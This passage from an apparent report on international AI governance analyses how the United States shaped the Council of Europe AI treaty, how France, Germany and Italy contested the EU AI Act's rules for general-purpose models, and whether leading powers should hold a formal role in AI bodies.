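For now the United States can bear the loss of goodwill, since it still gets what it most wants by dealing directly with Beijing and controlling chips. The loss would matter more if an American government wanted other countries to enforce an AI rule, for example by searching data centres for a stolen model. The Council could order every country to cooperate, but each country's police and regulators would decide how thoroughly to search.

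## The Council of Europe treaty: influence without a vote

The United States had a vote when it opposed the UN's scientific panel in 2026, but it had none two years earlier in the talks on the first binding international treaty on AI. It still won the argument over the treaty's most disputed article. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, adopted the treaty in May 2024 as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Countries that join promise to keep the use of AI consistent with all three. They must, for example, give people a way to challenge decisions an AI system has made about them.

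### Who could vote

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, has 46 members, including all 27 EU states as well as the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine. It is separate from the European Union and from the Council of the EU. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, but it also writes treaties that countries on other continents can join.

A Committee on AI, which began work in 2022, wrote the new convention. Only the 46 members of the Council of Europe had a vote. The Council lists five observer states that took part: Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States. Six other non-members (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay) also took part, along with the EU and 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry.

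The committee's text then went to the organisation's Committee of Ministers, which can adopt a treaty by two-thirds of the votes cast, or 31 votes if all 46 members vote. The EU's 27 states were therefore four votes short of adopting a treaty by themselves but had more than enough to block one, while the United States had no vote.

According to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU states, dominated the treaty talks. The study relies on seven anonymous interviews, mostly with people who took part. The Commission showed its influence early, in August 2022, when it told EU governments to stop engaging in the talks because it did not yet have a mandate to negotiate for them. The mandate came in November, and serious negotiations started only the following spring.

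### The closed drafting group

In September 2022 the committee gave the drafting to a smaller group of "potential Parties", meaning the EU and the states that could eventually join the treaty. This put the United States on the same footing as Germany or Norway, because the group was open to states that might join, whether or not they could vote. The group excluded the campaign groups, academics and companies that had observer status.

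The news site Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the United States had asked for the closed group so that governments' positions would not become public. Its anonymous sources, quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, claimed that the committee had never formally agreed to this. They said that Council of Europe staff, under pressure from Washington, had recorded the American proposal as a decision because they wanted the United States to sign the treaty.

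The official record, the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), treats the September decision as properly taken and does not mention who proposed it. Hoxtell found that the United States and the United Kingdom pushed for confidentiality and that some EU governments sided with them. The Commission had preferred open drafting but gave way. Officials defended the closed group as faster and complained that leaks made negotiating harder. So the Americans probably did ask for the closed group, but they had support from governments with votes.

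Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, wrote to the committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asking to join the group or at least observe it. Four member states supported closer observation. Schneider replied that the full committee would meet before and after each drafting session, so everyone could comment on the text. In January 2023 the committee kept the group as it was.

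Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* complained that the drafting committee had closed its meetings at the urging of non-members. *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, by the research and campaign group CAIDP, objected that non-member states could attend the drafting sessions while civil society could not. Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) focused on the treaty's content and asked the drafters to treat the recommendations of an earlier, more open committee as a minimum.

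Schneider's arrangement gave them some influence. They helped secure a duty to assess how AI systems affect human rights, and wording on environmental impact in the treaty's explanatory report. But they had little time to study each draft, and often had to repeat their written comments aloud to make sure governments had noticed them.

### The dispute over private companies

The first draft of the treaty covered companies. Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022) applied the treaty to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", although Statewatch described the draft as covering only the public sector. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) kept the phrase but dropped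 the first draft's list of banned practices, which had included the use of biometrics by public authorities to infer people's emotions.

The United States made clear from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and for companies working on their behalf. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and without one the Biden administration could do little to regulate companies other than government contractors, over which it already had authority. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position. By June 2023, Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) was warning that the push to exclude companies could make the treaty worthless.

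The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let governments opt out. The Americans wanted it to cover companies only if a government opted in. A government could avoid regulating its companies under either model, but under the Commission's it would have had to exempt them openly from a human rights treaty, which would have been embarrassing.

The drafts show the Commission's position weakening. In July, Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) no longer mentioned public or private actors. It applied to any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it still covered companies, but only by implication. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023), from December, had three competing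 versions:

- Option A kept the July wording.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, and required only "appropriate steps" for other private entities.
- Option C covered everyone, but let governments deal with the risks from private entities "progressively".

The dispute reached a stalemate at the committee's January 2024 meeting. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The summary described all five as observers, but the United Kingdom is a member and had a vote. In March, as diplomats gathered for the last round, CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reported that the treaty was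 close to collapse.

The final Article 3 is closest to Option B. Each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking other measures. The Commission won this requirement, though a government can change its declaration at any time.

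Suppose a city council uses software to look for benefit fraud, and a supermarket chain uses similar software to reject job applicants. The treaty's obligations apply to the council in every country that joins, but to the supermarket only where the government has chosen to apply them to private companies. Elsewhere, the government might argue that an existing law against discrimination already deals with the risk.

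| Version | Private companies | National security | National defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered on the same terms as public bodies | Could justify limits on certain individual rights | Excluded |
| January 2023 | Covered | No general exemption | Excluded |
| July 2023 | Not mentioned, but covered by implication | Exceptions that existing law already allowed | Same as national security |
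| December 2023 | Three options | Four options | Exclusion proposed |
| Final text, 2024 | Each party chooses how to address those not working for public bodies | Parties need not apply the treaty | Excluded |

### Security and defence

The two exemptions have different origins. The Council of Europe's founding statute places national defence outside its remit, and the treaty's first draft already excluded it, so nobody had to negotiate that exemption.

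The United States and the EU also disagreed about national security, roughly reversing the positions they took on companies. According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI. They argued that countries such as China, which use AI for surveillance and repression, would then have to accept limits on those uses before they could join. The EU's governments regard national security as their own responsibility and had kept it out of the EU's AI law, so they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The Americans eventually accepted that the Europeans would not change their position.

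This account of the American position comes from two of the seven interviews, one of them with a government participant, and the published drafts do not identify who proposed which option. The account does fit a report from the time. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* blamed the exemptions on the Commission's wish to match the EU's law, and described them as much broader than those in that law.

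The security exemption became looser at the end. One of the December options exempted governments from the treaty where they were protecting "essential" security interests, "if" they respected international law. The final text omits "essential" and makes respect for international law an "understanding" instead of a condition. A government that monitored protesters with facial recognition could claim that any security interest exempted the system from the treaty. It would still have to obey human rights law, but it would not have to provide the treaty's additional safeguards.

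Civil society organisations opposed this outcome throughout. In July 2023, ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* presented a joint letter to the committee that regretted the organisations' exclusion from the drafting group. A later open letter, ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. Governments did neither, although Hoxtell credits the organisations with the reference to international law.

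### Why the members gave way

The Council of Europe's members could have adopted a stronger treaty without the United States, but they chose not to try, mainly because many of them thought such a treaty would be worth much less. Germany, France, Spain and at least five other EU governments cared more about wide participation than about an ambitious text, so the Commission was defending a position that many EU member states did not consider essential. The organisation itself wanted the treaty to have global reach, like its 2001 convention on cybercrime, which the United States had joined.

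EU governments also gave up little in the compromise. Their own AI law would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty contained, so they had a good alternative if the talks failed. The Americans could also go on without a treaty, and their threat to stay out was effective because the Europeans wanted an American signature more than the Americans wanted the treaty.

The people most likely to lose were those in the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU and in other countries that might join the treaty later. Their governments had no equivalent law and could now join without applying the treaty's obligations to private companies.

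The United States had a limited de facto veto. It worked because some states with votes agreed with the United States. British officials had worried in 2022 about unnecessary burdens on companies, so part of the resistance would have existed without American pressure. The veto did not work on national security, where the EU's governments would not make concessions even though they wanted the United States to sign.

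Both sides benefited from limits on what they could concede. The American negotiators could point to Congress and the Commission to its mandate, and each side gave way on the subject where the other could not. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a negotiator who visibly cannot make a concession is in a strong position, because the other side must either accept this or go without an agreement.

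### Signatures and ratifications

The United States signed on 5 September 2024, the first day it could, along with the EU, the United Kingdom, Israel and six smaller European states. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The concession worked in the short term, since all five governments that had threatened to stay out signed.

A signature does not bind a country until it ratifies the treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that twenty states and the EU had signed by 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* reported that it did so in May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău. The treaty takes effect about three months after five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so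 at least four more ratifications are needed, including three from member states. The treaty was therefore not in force more than two years after its adoption.

The United States had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Hoxtell considered ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, who took office four months after the signature. Later ratification remains possible, since the United States took almost five years to ratify the cybercrime convention. But the treaty already contains the concessions, and the members had no way to make the weaker wording depend on ratification.

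By October 2026, only Norway, the EU and Ukraine had declared how they would apply the treaty to private actors. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI law. Ukraine chose the looser option of "other appropriate measures". The other signatories can wait until they ratify, so nobody yet knows how many will use the freedom that the United States won for them.

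### A weak treaty with many members

The treaty's defenders argue that a strict version would have added little in places that already had strict rules, such as the EU. Strict obligations for companies might also have kept out the United States, Japan and Canada, leaving a treaty among countries that already mostly agreed. A looser treaty can set a minimum for governments that have no AI rules. Schneider has argued that the rules had to be binding but flexible enough for countries to adapt them to their own legal systems.

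The treaty also matters because it covers public authorities, which run police forces, courts, prisons and benefit systems. People usually cannot switch to another provider when a government treats them unfairly. The treaty may help people in Europe even where national laws are vague, because the European Court of Human Rights could consult it and its explanatory report when it applies existing rights to AI. The parties can also add protocols later if they want stricter rules.

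Some evidence suggests that the treaty's reach could grow. Uruguay signed in September 2025, and Chile, Brazil, Ghana and South Korea were among the countries interested in becoming observers. The Council of Europe has also developed a voluntary method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, which any government can use without signing. Thirty countries sent people to a training course on the method in June 2025.

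Critics reply that the treaty is weakest on private companies. Karine Caunes of CAIDP argued that most risks to human rights and democracy come from the way these companies design and use AI. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national legislators, approved the draft unanimously in April 2024 but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The gap is especially wide for frontier AI, because private companies build nearly all the leading models, and governments that use them for national security can claim the national security exemption.

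The defenders' argument is reasonable, but it depends on countries joining. With one ratification so far, the treaty has weak obligations without wide reach. It would look better if Japan, Canada and several countries in Latin America or Africa ratified, even without the United States, because the looser text would have brought in governments that a stricter one might have lost. If only European countries ratify, the members will have weakened their own treaty for little gain.

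The first countries to ratify will write the rules for the conference of the parties, which will oversee the treaty and can consider changes to it. EU governments will probably be its largest group. Unless the United States ratifies, it will again have no vote, and the other governments will have to decide how much they still want to accommodate it.

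## The EU AI Act: three large states and a weighted vote

EU governments could accept a weak Council of Europe treaty because they were close to finishing a stricter law of their own. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets duties for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including frontier models. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three most populous countries, tried to keep binding duties out of that chapter. Together they had more than enough population to block the law, but they also needed a fourth state to join them.

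### How the EU makes a law

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. The Council, where national ministers meet, and the directly elected Parliament must then approve the same text. The Council decides about 80% of EU legislation by qualified majority, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*.

Parliament and the Council settle their differences in closed three-way meetings called trilogues. A few members of Parliament negotiate with the government that holds the Council's rotating presidency, and Commission officials take part. The presidency speaks for all the governments and needs a mandate from them, so it can't safely offer anything that a blocking minority would reject. When the full Council and Parliament vote, they nearly always accept the trilogue text unchanged.

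The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Act including conformity assessment and business registration requirement* dates the Council's position to 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out, and Parliament's to 14 June 2023. By then, general-purpose models had become one of the main subjects of the negotiations.

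### The blocking minority

The Act needed the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more states with over 35% of the population could therefore block it. According to the Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers*, the four-state minimum stops a very small number of populous countries from preventing a decision. Any 13 states can also block a law, because only 14 remain to vote for it.

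The official population shares for 2023, the year of the dispute, were 18.59% for Germany, 15.16% for France and 13.32% for Italy, a total of 47.07% (Council of the EU, *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518*, 2022).

| States voting against | Number | Share of population | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 47.07% | No, too few states |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 4 | 47.19% | Yes |
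| Germany, France, Austria, Malta | 4 | 35.87% | Yes |
| The seven largest states after the top three | 7 | 34.55% | No, too little population |
| The eight largest states after the top three | 8 | 36.88% | Yes |

If the three had voted against the Act and the other 24 governments in favour, it would have passed, even though those 24 represented only 52.93% of the population. Any fourth state could have joined them to block it, even Malta, with its half a million people. Abstaining would have been enough, because an abstention counts as a vote against.

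The last two rows show how much easier blocking is for the three. Without any of them, blocking takes at least eight states. The three would also have the most voting power on the Shapley-Shubik index, but the index can't show how easily they could find a partner on a particular subject.

### The breakdown of November 2023

In autumn 2023 Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models only, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that other companies can build products on. The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that Parliament also backed a tiered approach, so a compromise seemed close.

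On 9 November, some governments objected to any rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group (Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*). France and Germany led the resistance. The next day, Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical trilogue together because Spain no longer had a clear mandate (Table.Media's *AI Act*, 2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said that as they left, he would have given the rules a 0% or 10% chance of passing (IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

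Before any vote was held, the prospect of a blocking minority left the presidency with nothing to offer, although the three governments had not publicly named a fourth that would join them.

### The joint paper

On 18 November the three governments circulated a "non-paper", an unofficial document that sets out a position without formally committing anyone to it. In Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they welcomed the Act as a whole but wanted it to regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". It would have worked as follows:

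- Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document that describes a model's capabilities, limits, intended use, and test results on bias and security.
- A European body could help write guidelines and check that developers followed them.
- Companies could report breaches of the code to this body, which would make suspected violations public.
- There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem, the EU could introduce sanctions after a further study.

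The three also opposed a "two-tier approach", which ruled out the Spanish plan. They suggested basing the codes on the G7's Hiroshima principles, which they had helped write and the G7 had published less than three weeks earlier. They were thus using a voluntary text from a small group of governments to argue against binding rules in the EU.

They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications. A model that writes text does little harm until someone uses it to reject job applicants or give medical advice, and the Act already covered such uses. They also argued that rules for the models themselves would be untested, and harder for a young company to follow than for Google.

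The main weakness of this argument is that the duties would fall on the companies with the least information. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4 can't inspect the training data or correct the model, but it would be responsible for the results. The argument also doesn't suit frontier risks. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen isn't using a high-risk application, so only the model's developer can prevent the misuse.

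Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the paper a U-turn. Parliament's side would not accept it. Three days earlier, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said that leaving the subject to later measures might unblock the talks, but that he did not want this. Another technical meeting ended without progress on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

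### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Press reports agree on why France and Germany changed course. A Euractiv report reproduced by cur.at said the three governments did not want to hold back promising start-ups that might challenge American companies, and named Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Mistral was only a few months old, but its adviser Cédric O had been France's digital affairs minister and knew the government well.

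The joint paper names no company and refers only to a framework in which "European players can emerge". The reports are still convincing, because the paper's demands match what the two companies wanted and French officials made the same argument in public. How far the companies persuaded their governments is less clear. The French government already worried about depending on American technology and might have taken the same position anyway. American companies would also have gained from codes of conduct, and Verfassungsblog blamed lobbying by the largest technology companies for much of the resistance.

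The case for protecting a European alternative soon looked weaker. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard the argument about European independence. Later that year Aleph Alpha stopped competing on the largest models.

### What the three governments obtained

The decisive trilogue began on 6 December and took more than 36 hours of negotiation. The negotiators settled the rules for models fairly early and spent much of the remaining time on police use of facial recognition. The agreement kept the two levels that the three governments had opposed.

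| | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models, with extra duties for generative ones | All foundation models alike | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with "systemic risk" |
| Computing threshold | None | None | 10²⁵ operations in training |
| Basic duties | Reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, register the model | Publish a model card | Keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of training data |
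| Extra duties | Label AI content, prevent illegal output, summarise copyrighted training data | None | Test for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| Role of codes | Minor | Main instrument | One way to show compliance |
| Fines | Yes | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The threshold is 10²⁵ additions and multiplications during training. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would reach it in about a month. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has systemic risk, though a developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

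In December 2023 most observers thought that GPT-4, and perhaps Google's Gemini, had passed the threshold, but the models of Mistral and Aleph Alpha had not. The two levels therefore protected European start-ups better than Parliament's original text, which would have put the same basic duties on everyone. Outside estimates suggest that Mistral's larger models later passed the threshold, so the protection was temporary.

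The three states also obtained something close to the codes they had proposed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models and points developers to a code of practice instead. Independent experts drafted this code, and most leading laboratories signed it in 2025, although Meta refused. Unlike the code in the joint paper, it rests on legal duties that also apply to companies that don't sign.

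Even the joint paper's idea of a period without sanctions partly survived. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. The joint paper would have allowed sanctions only after repeated failures and a new political decision, whereas the Act made them available automatically after that year.

The three lost on the principle, because the Act regulates the models themselves and enforces those rules with fines. They did better on the details, but some of these would probably have gone their way without the paper, since Spain had proposed stricter rules for only the most powerful models before the dispute began.

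### Why they voted for the Act

The December deal still needed the Council's approval, and in January 2024 France was unhappy with it. Austria, Germany and Italy also had reservations, according to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*. The office of Bruno Le Maire, the French economy minister, asked for new talks with Parliament. Belgium, which had taken over the presidency, replied that there was no time, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy*. Parliament faced elections in June, and if the law had not passed before then, it might have been delayed by a year or more.

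The four states could have blocked the Act. They had 49.10% of the EU's population, according to the shares in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023). Italy had not said how it would vote, and without it the other three had 35.85%, which was enough population to block the Act but too few states.

Then Germany changed sides. The Free Democrats, a coalition party that ran the digital ministry, had objected to the red tape. On 30 January the German press reported that the minister, Volker Wissing, had dropped his opposition after a compromise within the government. That left France, Italy and Austria with 30.38% of the EU's population. To block the act, they would have needed at least one more state and almost five more percentage points, and no government of that size was offering to join them.

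On 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 states approved the text. French officials told Agence Europe that they had changed their position because "we have been heard", and a source mentioned a declaration accompanying the vote that met some governments' wishes (Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*). France also offered to host the AI Office, the Commission department that would supervise the models, and intended to be closely involved in its work wherever it was based. The other governments gave up little in side agreements like these, because they did not reopen the law.

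Italy's explanation conflicted with its earlier position. Alessio Butti, the responsible undersecretary, said that his country had always wanted clear rules and penalties "and not simple codes of conduct", according to Startupbusiness' *EU countries all agree on the text of the AI Act*. Eleven weeks earlier, Italy had signed a paper that proposed codes of conduct without initial penalties.

The three also had good reasons to want a law. They had supported the rest of the Act from the start, and without it companies might have faced 27 different national laws. Once they could no longer stop the chapter on models, voting against the Act would have gained them nothing and drawn attention to their defeat. Although the Act had come close to failing, ministers adopted it on 21 May 2024, again unanimously according to Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, quoted in Brussels Signal's *European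 Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

### Delay and simplification, 2025–2026

In 2023 the large states only had to prevent a decision. By 2025 the Act was law, and its duties for high-risk systems would start on 2 August 2026 unless the EU amended it. Governments that wanted a delay could not get one with a blocking minority. They needed the Commission to propose it, a qualified majority in the Council to back it and Parliament to agree.

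In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November, France and Germany called for a 12-month delay of the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed its amending law the next day (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

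The Commission must have written the proposal before the Berlin summit, so the call itself can't have caused it. Officials had heard the same demand from other governments and from industry for months. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show that their high-risk systems complied were also late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards only in October 2026. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late standards and slow national authorities as reasons for the change. French and German support probably made a delay easier to pass, but there would have been a strong case for one anyway.

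Parliament and the Council agreed on the text in early May 2026 and adopted it in June. It entered into force on 27 July. These are the main changes:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
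| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

France and Germany thus got at least the 12 months they had asked for, and 16 for the first group. The law also took AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). That suits Germany, which has one of the world's largest machinery industries. Parliament got a ban on "nudifier" applications, which was its idea.

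The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU mostly bought itself time. The point about time is fair for the high-risk rules, because most of the duties will be the same when they finally apply, but the Digital Omnibus also changed supervision. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the AI Office gained sole responsibility for certain systems built on general-purpose models. It can inspect these systems and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

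The rules for frontier models, which had nearly prevented agreement on the Act in 2023, did not change. The argument about missing standards did not apply to them, because the code of practice already existed. France and Germany had asked to delay only the high-risk rules, which affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers. The heaviest duties for models fall on a handful of companies, nearly all American.

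### Binding foreign companies

The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Suppose an American company sells access to a model in Europe without testing it for dangerous capabilities. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, order the company to reduce the risk and, if necessary, take the model off the European market. If the company had annual revenue of €40 billion, it could be fined up to €1.2 billion. It could challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

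The summit commitments had no such judge, as the dispute over Google's promises from Seoul showed. Under the Act, the Commission decides first and the court makes the final decision. But the Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use that power.

The United States has no vote in this process. In April 2025 its mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice, and the Commission published the finished code three months later. American officials could have more effect through trade talks, where they can link European digital rules to tariffs. But they would have to persuade the Commission to propose a change and then win over a qualified majority of member states and Parliament, whereas to get changes to the Council of Europe's AI treaty they needed only to threaten not to sign it.

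EU rules can also change what companies do elsewhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". It works best when a company can't easily leave the European market and when making a separate version for Europe would cost more than following the European rules everywhere. Tests for dangerous capabilities fit the second condition well, because a laboratory that has tested a model for Europe doesn't need to repeat the test for other markets. Labels on AI content fit it less well, since a company can add them for European users only.

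The first condition is less secure. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, mainly on data protection. A laboratory can also use a model internally for months before selling it, and the Act does little to regulate that use. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, an exemption France in particular had wanted.

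The EU's power over frontier models therefore depends on someone offering them in Europe. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the Commission could not make the company keep selling Fable 5 in Europe.

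## Whether the leading powers should have a written role

The EU's voting rule gives France, Germany and Italy more weight than small states, but it also limits how they can use it. No worldwide AI body has a comparable rule. The United States and China have influence anyway, so some researchers want to formalize that influence with a defined membership and vote. Others want middle-sized countries to pool their resources and bargain from a stronger position.

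### Arguments for leadership by a few

A small group can usually agree faster than a large one. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that a forum open to every state would have more legitimacy but would struggle to produce concrete results. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio in Canada and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, though the co-authors may not all agree with every recommendation.

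Speed matters more in governing AI than in most subjects because technical limits go out of date. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² a little over four years from now. Any limit stated in operations would need regular tightening, which two governments can agree on more quickly than 190 can.

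Secrecy is another argument for a small group. To check a limit on training, governments have to learn where each other's chips are and what they are used for. The United States might share this information with China in return for China's, but it would be much less willing to share it with every UN member. Russia likewise wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss AI in their command systems among themselves first.

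The third argument is that only the states whose companies build frontier systems can break a limit on them. Portugal, for example, would give up nothing by promising not to train the world's largest model, and the promise would not reassure anyone.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Universities and small cloud companies in dozens of countries own more than that. Few states could break the limit today, but nearly all would have to help enforce it.

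### Arguments against it

Governments outside the leading group made the main objections to a written role 70 years ago, when they negotiated the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs the dispute from the agency's archives. The 1955 American draft reserved seats on the governing board for the states that contributed most nuclear material and technical help. Burma feared a "monopoly", and Denmark saw "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the board and create a colonial situation at least as bad as any before it.

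Governments and scholars in middle-sized countries make similar complaints about AI. France's foreign minister objected in November when Trump, Xi and Putin met without the EU. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries without frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind. One co-author, K. VijayRaghavan, was the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, and others work in South Korea, Canada and Europe.

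A deal between the United States and China could also protect their lead. If they banned new frontier training but everyone kept using existing models, American and Chinese companies would still have the best ones, and a French or Indian company could no longer legally catch up. The deal might still be worth making if the danger is great enough. But other governments would have good reason to ask whether safety was the only motive, and if the negotiation were private, neither country would have to answer them.

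Agreements among a few leaders also tend to end when one of them leaves office. Biden's summit commitments lost American support within weeks of Trump's return. A treaty offers only limited protection, because states can leave treaties too, but it creates staff, a budget and a meeting schedule that a new government has to actively reject.

Writing down the leading powers' role could therefore make an arrangement more accountable and durable. It would do less to reduce exclusion, and might make exclusion permanent.

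### A core group for the summits

Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting the summit series into two tracks just before the Paris summit of February 2025, when the series still focused on advanced AI. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, and Track 2 with its public benefits, for a wider set of guests. Countries would qualify for Track 1 through criteria such as AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, expert talent and regulation. The members would review these criteria periodically.

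The suggested Track 1 members are Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the sixteen are the EU or its member states, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, which all took part in the Bletchley Park summit, would be limited to Track 2. Leading AI companies would join Track 1 as participants or observers.

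Track 1 countries would bid to host a summit and vote on the bids two years ahead, with the role rotating between regions where possible. A steering committee of Track 1 members would set the agenda on advanced AI. The host would set the agenda for Track 2 and keep the final say over what its summit publishes. No state could veto a declaration, though any could decline to sign it.

The committee would be the biggest change, because it would take some control over the agenda away from the host. With a committee in place, France would have found it harder to drop the work on risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. But its members would have to agree, which the memo says would probably be difficult, and it couldn't make the United States or China attend.

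### Intelsat: when a majority was not enough

In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat as one possible model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence. The United States had the technology to go ahead alone, but it chose to work with partners, partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. It preferred to negotiate with a small group because that was faster.

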